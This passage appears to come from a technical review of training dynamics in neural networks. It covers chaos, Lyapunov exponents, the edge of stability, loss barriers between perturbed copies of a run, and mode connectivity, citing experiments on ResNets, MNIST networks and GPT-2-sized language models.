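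An anomalous exponent is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Steady noise in a smooth bowl can also make Δ grow as √t over a long period, if the number of directions with curvature near c increases in proportion to c^(−1/2) as c approaches zero. The exponent also doesn't show whether there is aging. Detecting aging requires curves from several waiting times, and Kunin and colleagues measured distance from a single starting point for each network.

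### Two causes of broken ergodicity

In these experiments, networks show glassy behaviour when they have too few weights, whereas Li and Goldenfeld prove that linear regression loses ergodicity when it has too many. The results are compatible because they have different causes. A network that is too small cannot fit all its training examples at once, and barriers can separate its different imperfect solutions. The linear model has no such barriers, but the data provide no gradient in some directions, so training never changes the weights along them.

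| | Barriers | Untouched flat directions |
|---|---|---|
| Typical training loss at the end | Above zero | Zero |
| Adding weights | Tends to remove the obstacle | Leaves a larger share of the start untouched |
| Adding steady noise in every direction | Lets a run escape, given enough time | Makes the weights wander without limit |
| Adding weak weight decay | Can leave many separate minima | Erases the starting values |

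The evidence is stronger for flat directions as a cause than for barriers. The effect of flat directions is exact in the linear model, but experimenters only infer barriers in small networks from high final losses and flat stretches in displacement curves.

A system that ages may or may not keep a trace of its initial state. Folena and Zamponi distinguish weak ergodicity breaking, in which a system never reaches equilibrium but gradually loses all trace of its initial state, from strong ergodicity breaking, in which some trace remains forever. In p-spin models that mix two values of p, they found that a trace persisted for as long as they could compute, although physicists had long believed that p-spin glasses break ergodicity only weakly. The directions that training leaves untouched in a linear regression are a clear case of strong ergodicity breaking. To find out which kind applies to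 a small neural network that ages, one would have to compare its late weights with its initial ones.

### Moving weights and changing functions

Δ averages over all the weights, so it can hide differences between parts of a network. *Liquid and solid layers in a thermal deep learning machine* (2025) measured each layer separately and found that the central layers reached equilibrium while layers near the input and output were still almost frozen. *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (2026) applied the two-time method to the direction of highest curvature instead of the weights. This direction changed quickly at first and then aged. It gradually settled under SGD but kept shifting under Adam.

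More importantly, a large displacement need not change what the network computes. If the two-weight network moves from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5), Δ is 0.625, yet the output is the same for every input. A small displacement can also matter. If 100 of a million weights each change by 1, Δ is only 0.0001, but the changes may affect how the network classifies some images. The diffusion that Baity-Jesi and colleagues saw near zero loss could therefore be drift among equivalent networks or a slow change in how the network treats new inputs. To tell which, an experimenter can apply the same two-time comparison to the network's outputs on a fixed set of new inputs.

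## Measured rates of divergence between training runs

To test for chaos, an experimenter compares two runs at the same step and measures how fast the gap between them grows, whereas a two-time comparison measures how far one run moves. Training perturbed copies, as Danovski and colleagues do, gives the growth rate directly. The experimenter can also calculate it from the curvature of the loss along a single run, and this calculation shows where the growth comes from.

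### From curvature to a growth rate

Take two runs that use the same batches and whose weights differ by a tiny vector δ. The gradients at the two points differ by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian, so one step of gradient descent changes the gap to

(I − ηH)δ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. After T steps, the gap is

(I − ηH_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηH₁)(I − ηH₀)δ

with one Hessian for each point along the run. Let G be the largest factor by which this product can lengthen a vector. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent is (ln G)/T, and the Lyapunov exponent proper is its limit for an endless run.

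A program can estimate the exponent without storing these enormous matrices. It keeps one vector during training and, at every step, multiplies it by I − ηH, records the logarithm of the vector's growth factor, and rescales the vector to length one. The average of these logarithms is the estimate.

Along a direction with curvature λ, a step with learning rate η multiplies the gap between two runs by 1 − ηλ. If η = 0.1, a curvature of 5 halves the gap. A curvature of −1 widens it by 10%, because gradient descent moves two points near the top of a ridge apart. A curvature of 25 multiplies it by −1.5, because both runs overshoot so far that the gap changes sign and grows by half. The gap grows if the curvature is negative or above 2/η. Herrmann, Granz and Landgraf, in *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD* (2022), call such a direction locally chaotic.

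A run can have a locally chaotic direction at every step without being chaotic. Suppose η = 0.1 and two directions have curvatures −2 and 5, which swap at every step. Each step stretches the gap between two runs by a factor of 1.2 along one direction and halves it along the other, so every two steps shrink the gap to 0.6 of its size. A chaotic run must still have a locally chaotic direction at some steps, because no gap can grow if no step has negative curvature or curvature above 2/η.

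### What a finite run can measure

Exponential separation during part of a run is not evidence of chaos, as the two runs leaving the hilltop of the double well showed. The finite-time exponent can stay positive after the gap between runs stops growing. If the gap grows a thousandfold in the first 30 steps and then stays the same, the exponent is 0.23 after 30 steps and 0.0023 after 3,000.

Overparameterized networks also have directions in which the loss is flat. The curvature along these directions is zero, so each step multiplies the gap between two runs by exactly 1 and the exponent is zero. The largest exponent of such a network is therefore unlikely to be negative even if training is completely regular, so two runs staying apart is not evidence of chaos either.

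### Growth from negative curvature

Herrmann and colleagues calculated the full Hessian at every training step, which limited them to small networks, one with a single hidden layer of 20 neurons and one convolutional. They trained both with SGD on small images of handwritten digits (USPS) and clothing (FashionMNIST). For most of training, practically no curvature exceeded 2/η, so nearly all the locally chaotic directions had negative curvature.

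They then removed the part of every update that lay along locally chaotic directions. The networks got stuck at much higher losses and lower accuracies. When the removal began only after 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 steps, learning slowed from that point. Removing all the directions of positive curvature instead made little difference. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that SGD needs locally chaotic dynamics to perform well.

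The experiment supports the weaker conclusion that learning needs directions of negative curvature. It doesn't show that learning needs chaos, because those directions also lead away from saddles. For example, in the two-weight network with loss (xy − 1)²/2, the gradient at (0.1, 0.1) points exactly along the diagonal, where the curvature is −0.97. If we remove that direction from the update, nothing is left, and the run stays at a loss of 0.49. Ordinary gradient descent with η = 0.5 goes from the same point to (1, 1) without any chaos.

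Over whole runs, the finite-time exponents started positive and fell towards zero. Herrmann and colleagues also trained copies from the same seed after moving the starting weights by a distance of 0.1. The gap grew to about 1 and was still growing after the accuracy had levelled off. Two networks with independent random weights would start about 6.4 apart. The gap after t steps fitted √(αt² + βt), where the βt term comes from a random walk and the αt² term from steady drift. Such growth has an exponent of zero because each doubling takes longer than the last. For example, a gap proportional to t doubles between steps 100 and 200, but takes until step 400 to double again.

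Herrmann and colleagues describe this late phase as "edge-chaotic", but without exponential separation it isn't chaotic. They could not train long enough to see whether the gap stops growing. When they started copies closer together than 0.1, the gaps behaved more randomly, which they attribute to numerical error. Their direct comparison is therefore a weaker test of the theory at very small separations, where the theory should be most accurate.

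### Exponential separation in full-batch training

Full-batch training removes the randomness, and runs have diverged much faster in experiments that use it. Danovski and colleagues trained their 83-weight network to distinguish three iris species from four measurements of each flower. At η = 0.01 the loss fell steadily, and the copies drifted apart slowly and unevenly, with no exponential phase, for perturbations as large as 10⁻² and as small as 10⁻¹⁴.

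Danovski and colleagues think the most likely cause of the divergence is the cross-entropy loss, which is standard for classification. This loss keeps falling as a successful network's outputs grow, so the weights keep moving outwards, and runs that move outwards in slightly different directions get further apart. They first suspected a random walk along flat directions, but they found no weights that travelled a long way and ended up close to where they began, as weights in a random walk should.

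At η = 1 the loss still fell close to zero, but not steadily, and many gaps clearly grew exponentially for a time within the first 200 steps. The average exponent over 500 starting networks was about 0.33 per step, so the gap doubled about every two steps. This average leaves out about a tenth of the starts, for which the exponential fit was poor or the exponent was below 0.05. Counting those as zero would lower the average to about 0.30. For small perturbations, the exponent hardly depended on the perturbation's size. Late in the runs the gaps often oscillated with a short period, which looks more like a stable cycle than chaos.

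Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, repeated the measurement on a network with 50,890 weights and all 60,000 MNIST training images. At η = 10 the average exponent over 50 starts was about 0.68, so the gap nearly doubled at every step. The number of starts with a clear exponential phase rose from none at low learning rates to practically all at high ones, with the change occurring between η = 1 and η = 10.

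Part of this change comes from how they counted sensitive starts. A start counted as sensitive if its exponent exceeded 0.05 per step and an exponential curve fitted the gap well. Where the curvature is −c, the exponent is ln(1 + ηc), which exceeds 0.05 when c > 0.51 at η = 0.1 but when c > 0.0051 at η = 10. More starts would therefore pass at high learning rates even if the curvature along the runs did not depend on the learning rate. Dividing the exponent by η would help to separate this effect from a real change in the motion.

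The learning rates are hard to compare with those used in practice because most of these networks started with weights that had a standard deviation of 1, whereas common schemes use smaller weights when a neuron has many inputs. With these weights, a hidden neuron that adds up a hundred bright pixels receives a signal with a standard deviation of about 10. Inputs of that size are far into the flat part of the tanh activation function, where gradients are tiny, which probably helps explain why training at η = 7.5 works at all. But a convolutional network with much smaller initial weights gave a similar result.

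### Does chaos speed up learning?

Jiménez-González and colleagues found that the network reached 90% test accuracy fastest at a learning rate of η ≈ 7.5, almost exactly the rate at which all starting points became sensitive. They saw the same pattern on the iris data, with other activation functions, with weight decay and with a second hidden layer. It also appeared on CIFAR-10, in a network with 789,258 weights and a target accuracy of only 30%. They argue that chaotic motion lets the network explore many settings before it settles on one, and that training is fastest when exploration and descent are balanced.

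A simpler possible explanation for the coincidence is that larger steps speed up training until they start to overshoot. In a bowl-shaped loss with curvature 1 in one direction and 0.1 in the other, the distance to the minimum along the slower direction takes 69 steps to halve at η = 0.1. At the best learning rate, about 1.82, it halves in under four steps. At η = 2 the run no longer converges. Training in this example is therefore fastest just below the learning rate at which it fails, even though the gap between any two runs shrinks at every learning rate below 2.

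To show that chaos itself helps, one would have to change the sensitivity while keeping the learning rate fixed. Herrmann and colleagues came closest by removing the locally chaotic directions, but this also removed much of the useful descent. In preliminary results on 5,000 MNIST images, Danovski and colleagues found that training runs separated exponentially at η = 1, where the loss fell slowly and steadily, so a network can be sensitive to its starting point without learning especially fast.

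### The edge of stability

Large learning rates also bring training to the edge of stability. The main finding of Cohen and colleagues' *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), as Farid summarises it, is that the sharpness in full-batch training rises until it reaches 2/η and then hovers there. Cohen and colleagues call the rise progressive sharpening. While the sharpness hovers, the loss goes up and down from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods.

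On a quadratic loss, a run whose sharpness exceeded 2/η would swing ever more widely and diverge, but in a neural network the swings change the sharpness. Farid describes a reduced model by Damian and colleagues (2022) with two variables, the position along the sharpest direction and the sharpness itself. Once the sharpness passes 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. The growing swings carry the weights through regions where the loss curves differently, which on balance lowers the sharpness. When the sharpness drops below 2/η, the swings shrink and progressive sharpening resumes.

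Curvature near 2/η and a loss that repeatedly rises can both occur without chaos. On the two-step cycle of the double well at η = 1.1, the average curvature is 1.86, close to 2/η = 1.82, and the loss rises at every second step. But each cycle shrinks a small gap between runs to 0.18 of its size, so the Lyapunov exponent is −0.86 per step and neighbouring runs quickly become identical.

Sharpness depends only on the current weights, whereas chaos depends on the product of many steps. Chaos and a sharpness near 2/η can also occur at different times in one run. At η = 7.5 and η = 10, Jiménez-González and colleagues found exponential separation in the first few dozen steps, while the sharpness stayed close to 2/η once training had stabilised. Danovski and colleagues call η = 1 the edge of stability because of how the loss behaved there, and they inferred from other work that the sharpness would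 be high enough.

### Predicting the average path

A run at the edge of stability combines fast swings with slow progress. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues described the slow progress with a differential equation, the central flow, which follows the average position without tracking each swing.

A simple version of the calculation has one direction of oscillation. Suppose the weights alternate between distances q and −q from their average position along the sharpest direction. The average of the two gradients is then approximately

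∇L + ½q²∇S

where S is the sharpness. The swings therefore have the same effect as an added force towards lower sharpness. The flow moves the average position against this combined gradient, with q² chosen at each moment so that S stays at 2/η. In the two-weight network, the swings go across the valley xy = 1, and the extra term pushes the average position along the valley towards (1, 1), where the sharpness is lowest.

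According to Farid, the central flow predicts the loss curves of real networks. The swings may still be irregular, since averages can be predictable even when single steps are not. For example, the long-run averages of the double well at η = 2 have exact formulas although its runs are chaotic. But where the flow is accurate, any chaos in the swings has little influence on where the run goes. Two averaged paths can still separate at a ridge, where the curvature is negative.

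### From the edge of stability to chaos

In small models, raising the learning rate further leads from the edge of stability to chaos. On the valley xy = 1 of the two-weight network, the sharpness is x² + y², which is at least 2. If the learning rate η is below 1, some minima have a sharpness below the stability limit of 2/η, and a run that starts near a sharper minimum can move along the valley to one of these. In one of Farid's examples, with η = 0.95, the loss first rises tenfold, and the run then settles where the sharpness is 2.01, just below the limit of 2.11. Above η = 1 there are no stable minima, so the swings cannot die out. On the line x = y they follow the period-doubling sequence of the double well, which ends in chaos at about η = 1.3023.

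Farid looked for a similar period-doubling sequence in a transformer with a single block, trained with full batches on sequences generated by a random rule. He used three seeds and 56 learning rates η between 0.02 and 4, and 48 of the 56 learning rates worked with each seed. In these runs, the final sharpness was typically 7% above 2/η. Below η = 0.05, the loss alternated up and down at almost every step while slowly declining overall. At higher learning rates, the fluctuations were larger and less regular. Farid does not claim a full period-doubling sequence, because the drift of the loss hid any cycle longer than two steps.

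He then calculated finite-time exponents for 26 of the runs. If one fixed direction had stayed 7% above the limit, a gap along it would have grown by 30% every two steps. The largest growth he measured was 1.9% every two steps, and in some runs there was none. The exponent was therefore at most 0.009 per step, so a gap would take more than 70 steps to double. Growth was slower because between two and six directions exceeded the limit at any time and kept changing places. As in the earlier example with two directions, a gap stretched at one step need not be stretched at the next. The transformer was clearly at the edge of stability, but its motion was at most weakly chaotic. These figures come from one tiny model in a single-author preprint, so they show that training can be at the edge of stability without being strongly chaotic, but not how often this happens.

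### Transient and lasting chaos

Chaos that lasts is easiest to establish for a loss with many tiny wells. In *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent*, Kong and Tao add ripples of the form ε sin(x/ε) to a smooth loss. The ripples are only ε high, but their curvature reaches 1/ε, so if η is much larger than ε, a step multiplies a small gap by about (η/ε) sin(x/ε). Averaging the logarithm over a whole ripple gives an exponent of

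ln(η/ε) − ln 2

which is positive once η exceeds 2ε. With η = 0.1 and ε = 10⁻⁶ it is 10.8, so each step enlarges a tiny gap about 50,000 times.

Kong and Tao ran this example for a million steps with the smooth loss x⁴/4. Although the method uses no randomness, the positions visited in a single run closely matched the Boltzmann distribution that SGD would have at a temperature of 0.025. They suggest that noise in the training data might create similar ripples in the loss of a neural network.

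They also trained a network of 113 weights with full batches to predict the noise made by an aerofoil. At η = 0.0005, training converged to a local minimum. At η = 0.02, starting from the same weights, the loss was still fluctuating between about 0.09 and 0.11 after 14 million steps. This is good evidence that the motion lasts but weaker evidence that it is chaotic, because several regular oscillations with unrelated frequencies can also look random. The network also did not explore much, since one weight they followed late in the run stayed between 0.202 and 0.2045. The 83-weight iris network moved more wildly at η = 5, alternating between near-periodic and irregular phases, but by then it classified flowers no better than chance.

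In networks that do learn, the chaos seems to be temporary. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026), in *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, studied the MNIST network again at η = 10. They reduced its weights at each step to a single number, chosen to preserve the distances between the weights at different steps as closely as possible. The gap between copies grew exponentially for about 30 steps and then levelled off, as it had in the full set of weights.

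A gap that has reached the size of the whole region cannot grow any further, whether or not the motion is still chaotic, so we cannot tell from the levelling off when the chaos ended. At an exponent of 0.68, a difference of 10⁻⁸ reaches size 1 after about 27 steps. Starting with a smaller perturbation, or repeatedly shrinking the gap back to a tiny size, would show how long the sensitivity lasts. The runs often settled at a nearly constant value after the gap had levelled off, which is better evidence that the sensitivity is temporary, because on a chaotic attractor they would have kept moving irregularly.

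The separation nevertheless affected where the runs ended. For each learning rate, Jiménez-González and colleagues compared the endpoints of one run and 25 copies that started from very slightly different weights. The endpoints lay close together below η ≈ 7.5 and spread out above it. They interpret the scattered endpoints as different local minima, but they did not measure the loss between them, so the endpoints could also be different points in one flat valley.

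## Experiments that copy a run and perturb it

If the loss rises along the straight line between two endpoints, there is a hill on that line. Researchers have applied this test to pairs of runs that share their early history, to find out when a run's destination becomes fixed. The usual experiment has five steps:

1. Choose starting weights, either random or from an earlier training run.
2. Train the network for t steps.
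3. Copy its complete state, then either change one copy slightly or give the copies different batches from that point on.
4. Train both copies to the end.
5. Measure the loss barrier between them.

If the copies end with weights θ and θ′, the barrier is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)

The first term is the loss of a network whose weights are a mixture of the two copies' weights. The other terms subtract the loss that network would have if loss changed linearly from one copy to the other. Some papers instead subtract the average loss of the two copies, which makes little difference if both have trained equally well. If there is practically no barrier, the networks are linearly mode connected, meaning they lie in one linearly connected basin.

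In the double well with η = 0.5, copies of a run that start at 1.70 and 1.75 end in different wells. If we add the 0.05 after the first step, when the run from 1.70 is at 0.0935, both copies end at +1, with no barrier between them. The smallest change that alters the outcome is 0.032 at the start, 0.094 after one step, 0.14 after two and 0.73 once the run has reached the minimum. A run can therefore become less sensitive to perturbation as it proceeds, even though the landscape and learning rate stay the same and the motion is not chaotic.

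### When the destination becomes fixed

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues gave each copy its own random data order and random alterations of the training images. They measured the barrier in classification error rather than loss, and called a network stable if the error rose by less than 2% along the line. They wanted to know why some sparse subnetworks can train alone to full accuracy, and found that the sparsest ones did so only if they were stable.

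Among the full networks copied at the start of training, only the smallest was stable. For the others, the error at the middle of the line between the trained copies rose to the level of random guessing. Copies made later in training ended in the same basin, but how late they had to be made varied widely between networks.

| Network | Data | Share of training before copies end in one basin |
|---|---|---|
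| LeNet | MNIST | None |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Copies made later have less time to drift apart, which could produce the same pattern. Frankle and colleagues tested this explanation on the two CIFAR-10 networks by restarting the learning rate schedule and training every pair of copies for the full number of steps. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment.

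Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues looked more closely at the early training of a ResNet-20 in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*. The barrier between copies disappeared if the parent had trained for two to three epochs (passes through the data) before the split. This also happened at a constant learning rate, so scheduled drops in the learning rate are not the cause.

They also tracked the matrix K, which contains the products of the network's gradients on different examples. K changed quickly while the run's endpoint was still undetermined and more slowly afterwards. To find out what the network had learned by a given point, they replaced it with a linear approximation around its current weights and trained only that approximation. Switching after three to four epochs gave at most a third of the error that switching at the start did. So the network learns many of its useful features in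 the same few epochs that determine where it will end up.

Fort and colleagues call this early period chaotic, but their experiment can't establish chaos, because the copies receive different batches at every step. Even in a simple bowl, where the gap between two runs with the same noise shrinks at every step, runs with different noise stay apart. In the example with η = 0.1 and λ = σ = 1, they are typically 0.32 apart. To separate the sensitivity of training from the effect of fresh noise, an experimenter has to change one copy once and then give both copies the same batches.

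### A change of one bit

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, then repeated the run, changing only one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that 32-bit arithmetic allows. Such a change might turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313.

The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two, and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, both were about 90% accurate. But the 100 networks that Summers and Dinneen trained with different one-bit changes varied roughly as much as 100 networks with entirely different random starting weights. Two networks with entirely different starting weights disagreed on 10.7% of the test images. A small language model showed the same pattern.

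In a single-layer network, by contrast, the whole training path stayed close to the original after a one-bit change. This agrees with the theory of linear models, whose loss has no barriers to separate the copies.

Another of their experiments seems to conflict with the finding that a network's final basin is fixed early in training. They trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs, then allowed random differences. The final accuracies varied nearly as much as when the differences were present from the start. Both results can hold if networks in the same basin can still differ in accuracy. Fort and colleagues found that copies in the same basin classified some test images differently, though they disagreed less than copies in different basins. This explanation remains untested because neither experiment measured both the spread in accuracy and the barriers for the same set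 of networks.

One-bit differences also arise in ordinary training, because the order in which processors add numbers affects the rounding. A mixture-of-experts model sends each piece of text to a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) describes how dividing the work differently among processors changes the rounding, which can switch a piece of text to another expert. The model's output can then change abruptly, whereas a Lyapunov exponent describes only small differences that grow smoothly.

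### The butterfly effect

*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) combined the single small change with the barrier test. Both copies received the same batches and the same random image alterations, and the computers did all the arithmetic in a fixed order, so without a perturbation the two copies ended up identical.

Their main experiments trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. The learning rate rose from near zero to 0.1 during the first 2% of training, a period called warm-up, and then fell steadily. They used two kinds of perturbation and expressed the size of each relative to the size of the initial weights. A batch perturbation follows the gradient on an extra batch, which imitates one more training step. A Gaussian perturbation adds random noise to the weights, scaled in each layer in proportion to that layer's random initial weights.

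At the start of training, a batch perturbation of 0.01% produced a large barrier. Even changing a single weight was enough, although this change was much smaller than the errors that ordinary hardware introduces. The same perturbations had much less effect when applied after 125 steps, 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through training, only perturbations of about 10% produced any barrier.

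The direction of the perturbation made little difference at the start, but later the network was more sensitive to batch perturbations than to Gaussian ones. This is likely because the loss changes along a gradient but is flat in most random directions.

Kwok and colleagues then varied the training procedure. A network with 8 layers was more stable than one with 20 narrower layers, but the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from width alone. Making the warm-up ten times as long also improved stability. Combining the wider network with the longer warm-up helped further, but perturbations at the start of training still led to barriers. Training was less stable with Adam than with plain SGD. The effects of batch size and weight decay are unclear because the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on both.

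The benefit of a longer warm-up suggests that large early steps, which can overshoot, contribute to the sensitivity. If every step were tiny, a longer warm-up would only slow the run down along the same path, and the copies would separate by the same total amount.

### Fine-tuning after more pre-training

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on a new task. Sensitivity falls during training, and image classifiers that had trained for longer were generally more stable in fine-tuning too. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 after training it on CIFAR-100, perturbations of up to 1% left almost no barrier, while the same network with random starting weights developed large barriers.

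Language models did not follow this pattern consistently. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned published checkpoints of the language model MultiBERT, taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On two of the five tasks, the one with the most pre-training developed the largest barriers. The same happened when they trained OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on mathematics problems. They speculate that long pre-training fits the model too closely to the original data and makes it brittle.

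A less stable model could still be more accurate. On one of the two tasks, deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the version with the most pre-training reached 91% accuracy and the one with the least reached 84%. The fine-tuning results average only two runs per setting, so they are less certain than the main ResNet-20 results.

### Could the copies differ only in the order of their neurons?

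A barrier can separate two networks that compute the same function. For example, a network that adds the outputs of two ReLU neurons computes the absolute value of its input when the input weights are (1, −1), because one neuron handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones. The weights (−1, 1) give the same function. Halfway between these settings, both weights are zero, so the network always outputs zero. With the absolute value as the target, its squared-error loss on inputs of ±1 is then 1/2. If we swap the neurons of one network before drawing the line between the two networks, their weights coincide and the barrier disappears.

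Entezari and colleagues conjectured that this explains most barriers between networks that SGD finds from different starts. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) formulates the conjecture this way: independently trained networks would all lie in one approximately convex basin of low loss once their neurons are suitably reordered. Ainsworth and colleagues supported the conjecture with algorithms that match the neurons of one network to those of another. According to *BUMP* (2026), their demonstration worked only for networks that used layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within each layer, and were 16 to 32 times wider than usual. Jordan and colleagues later extended it to other types of network.

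Transformers required more than reordering, because some of their internal signals can also be transformed continuously, for example by rotation, and the next set of weights can undo the effect. *BUMP* credits Theus and colleagues (2025), who used these additional symmetries, with first demonstrating linear connections between transformers. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) develops the approach for independently trained language and image models.

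Copies of one run begin with their neurons in the same order, so they can differ by a reordering only if training makes some neurons swap roles. Kwok and colleagues tested for this by applying Ainsworth and colleagues' matching algorithms to their perturbed ResNets, but the barriers did not shrink. They also used a similarity measure that ignores neuron order to compare the signals in the last block of each pair of networks. Pairs with higher barriers had less similar signals.

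The failed matching is only suggestive, because the algorithms may miss the best reordering. Kwok and colleagues respond that in other studies the same algorithms at least lowered the barriers between networks from different starts. However, their ResNets had ordinary width, and matching works less well there than in wider networks. A direct comparison would require applying the algorithms to ResNet-20s trained with the same settings from different random weights.

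The one-bit experiments give more direct evidence. Reordering a network's neurons never changes its predictions, so copies that disagree on around a tenth of the test images cannot be the same network in a different order. Some reordering might still put them in one basin, since networks in the same basin can compute different functions.

### Perturbed transformers

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 124-million-weight GPT-2 language models from random starts. At step 200 of 9,536, when the learning rate had just reached its peak, they replaced one of the 256 passages of text in the batch for one of two copies of a network. The copies were identical to the last bit before that step and received the same data after it. The experiment used eight seeds and three replacement passages for each, making 24 pairs.

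By the end of training, the networks in each pair were on average 235 apart, compared with 533 for networks with different seeds. The barrier between them was 0.15, compared with 4.93 for different seeds. Changing one batch therefore produced 44% of the distance that changing the seed did, but only 3% of the barrier. Speck and Shepard conclude that the change moved the network within its basin. A barrier of 0.15 is still noticeable, since it corresponds to a 16% rise in perplexity, a standard measure of how uncertain a language model is about the next word.

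The content of the passage barely affected how far the network moved. Prose about a real person, prose about an invented person and random keyboard characters all led to the same final distance within about 2%. Reordering of neurons does not explain this distance, because corresponding neurons in a network and its twin still responded similarly. The cosine similarity of their activations was between 0.82 and 0.96, compared with close to zero for networks with different seeds.

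Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, perturbed the weights of a 76.8-million-parameter language model at ten points during its 5,000 training steps. They also perturbed the running averages that Adam keeps and found effects of similar size, so the optimiser's state can matter as much as the weights.

The effect depended strongly on when the perturbation was made. After a weight perturbation of 10⁻⁵ at step 2,000, the two copies ran for 200 steps, and their next updates then differed by 96% of an update's length. After the same perturbation at step 4,000, the difference was 4%. In the first case, the copies' most likely next words also differed at 35.7% of positions, although their losses stayed close. Liu and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the copies' updates as nearly independent, because two independent updates of equal length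 would differ by about 141%, close to the 143% measured when the copies received different batches.

The sensitive point came before the stable one in each of three runs with different seeds, so sensitivity fell late in training, as in the ResNets. But the sensitive points were 30% to 70% of the way through training, much later than in Kwok and colleagues' experiments. Liu and colleagues did not measure barriers, so the copies may have differed in their predictions while staying in the same basin.

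The timing may also reflect the learning rate more than any special state of the network. Across the ten points, the learning rate had a correlation of 0.98 with the final difference between updates, compared with 0.64 for the sensitivity score that Liu and colleagues developed. In OLMo, a larger model with 1.5 billion weights, perturbations changed the most likely next word at only about 2% of positions.

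### Does the gap grow exponentially?

In the linear theory of small perturbations, the distance between two runs can grow as e^(λt). Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance nor the barrier grew exponentially during training. This seems to contradict the positive Lyapunov exponents that Danovski and colleagues and Jiménez-González and colleagues measured in small networks.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the time scale. At the average rates in those networks, a perturbation grows ten-thousandfold in 14 to 28 steps. If something similar happened in the ResNet-20, a graph of 25,000 steps would show only what happened after that growth.

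The ResNet-20 results show signs of this. While a gap is small enough to grow exponentially, a perturbation ten times as large produces a gap ten times as large. But Kwok and colleagues found nearly the same curves for perturbations of very different sizes, so they averaged them. These curves must therefore come from a stage where the linear theory no longer applied. In their fine-tuned ResNet-50s, perturbations of 0.001% and 1% also both led to final distances of about 40.

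Those average rates also come from runs at much higher learning rates, η = 1 and η = 10, while Kwok and colleagues' learning rate started near zero and never exceeded 0.1. Even with constant curvature, the growth rate would change with the learning rate. Suppose the loss has curvature −1 along the perturbation, and the learning rate rises linearly from zero to 0.1 over 500 steps. Ignoring momentum, the gap after t steps is then about e^(t²/10,000) times its initial size, so it grows less than threefold in the first 100 steps but about 8,100-fold in the first 300.

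The barrier should not grow exponentially in any case, because it measures the height of any hill in the loss between two copies, not the distance between them. In the double well, the loss curves upwards everywhere to the right of 0.577, so two copies in that region have no barrier between them, however quickly they separate.

Speck and Shepard's GPT-2 runs show part of the early growth. For one of the three passages, the average distance was 1.4 after 49 steps, 8.7 after 99, 220 halfway through training and 237 at the end. Between the first two measurements, the distance doubled about every 19 steps. At that rate, it would have passed 237 within another 100 steps, so the growth must have slowed considerably. It may never have been exponential, because the two early points fit growth in proportion to t^2.6 just as well, where t is the number of steps.

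The runs may separate rapidly for a limited time and then much more slowly. That would fit all these results, as well as the finite-time exponents that Herrmann and colleagues measured, which started positive and fell towards zero. One could test this on a ResNet by recording the distance between the runs at every step, using perturbations of very different sizes and arithmetic more precise than 32-bit. If the early growth is exponential, each tenfold reduction in the perturbation should delay the levelling off by the same number of steps.

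### What a barrier leaves open about behaviour

Networks can behave identically despite a high barrier between them, as the two-neuron network shows. Copies of the linear model whose second input is always zero during training have no barrier between them, but they can behave very differently on new inputs where it is nonzero. A barrier measured on one set of data gives no information about inputs that vary in ways the data does not.

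Average scores can hide differences even on familiar kinds of input. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, a perturbation changed a model's answers to 28 of 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday physics but left its accuracy at 56%, because as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Differences also accumulate when a model writes, because each word depends on the words before it. At the sensitive point in training, the two copies produced identical texts less than 1% of the time.

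Even when no barrier separates two networks, training may never move from one to the other. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated Frankle and colleagues' experiment with a 110-layer ResNet and measured the curvature along the low-loss lines between copies. Changes in curvature can confine a noisy run even where the loss is flat, because noise tends to push the weights towards regions of low curvature. The paper finds that these "entropic barriers" become more important later in training.

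How far a network's weights have moved is an equally poor guide to what the network has retained. Fifty steps after Speck and Shepard inserted a passage, networks that had seen it predicted it measurably better than networks that had seen a different one, for all eight seeds. By the end of training, the passage had moved the weights more than a hundred times as far as it had at fifty steps, but Speck and Shepard could no longer detect that the networks had seen it.

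## Maps of which starting points lead where

Perturbing one run covers only the neighbourhood of one starting point. To cover a larger region, researchers train a network for every point of a fine grid whose axes are two directions in weight space or two settings, such as learning rates. They colour each point by the outcome of its run, then repeat the procedure on a small patch that contains a boundary between colours. A fractal boundary keeps showing new detail as they zoom in, whereas a smooth one eventually looks like a straight line.

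In the double well at η = 0.5, the map is a line with stripes that get narrower towards √5. Each stripe is one solid colour. Maps of larger networks are harder to read because they show a two-dimensional slice through a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and because a run that has not settled when the experimenter stops it may get the wrong colour.

### Two weights out of nine

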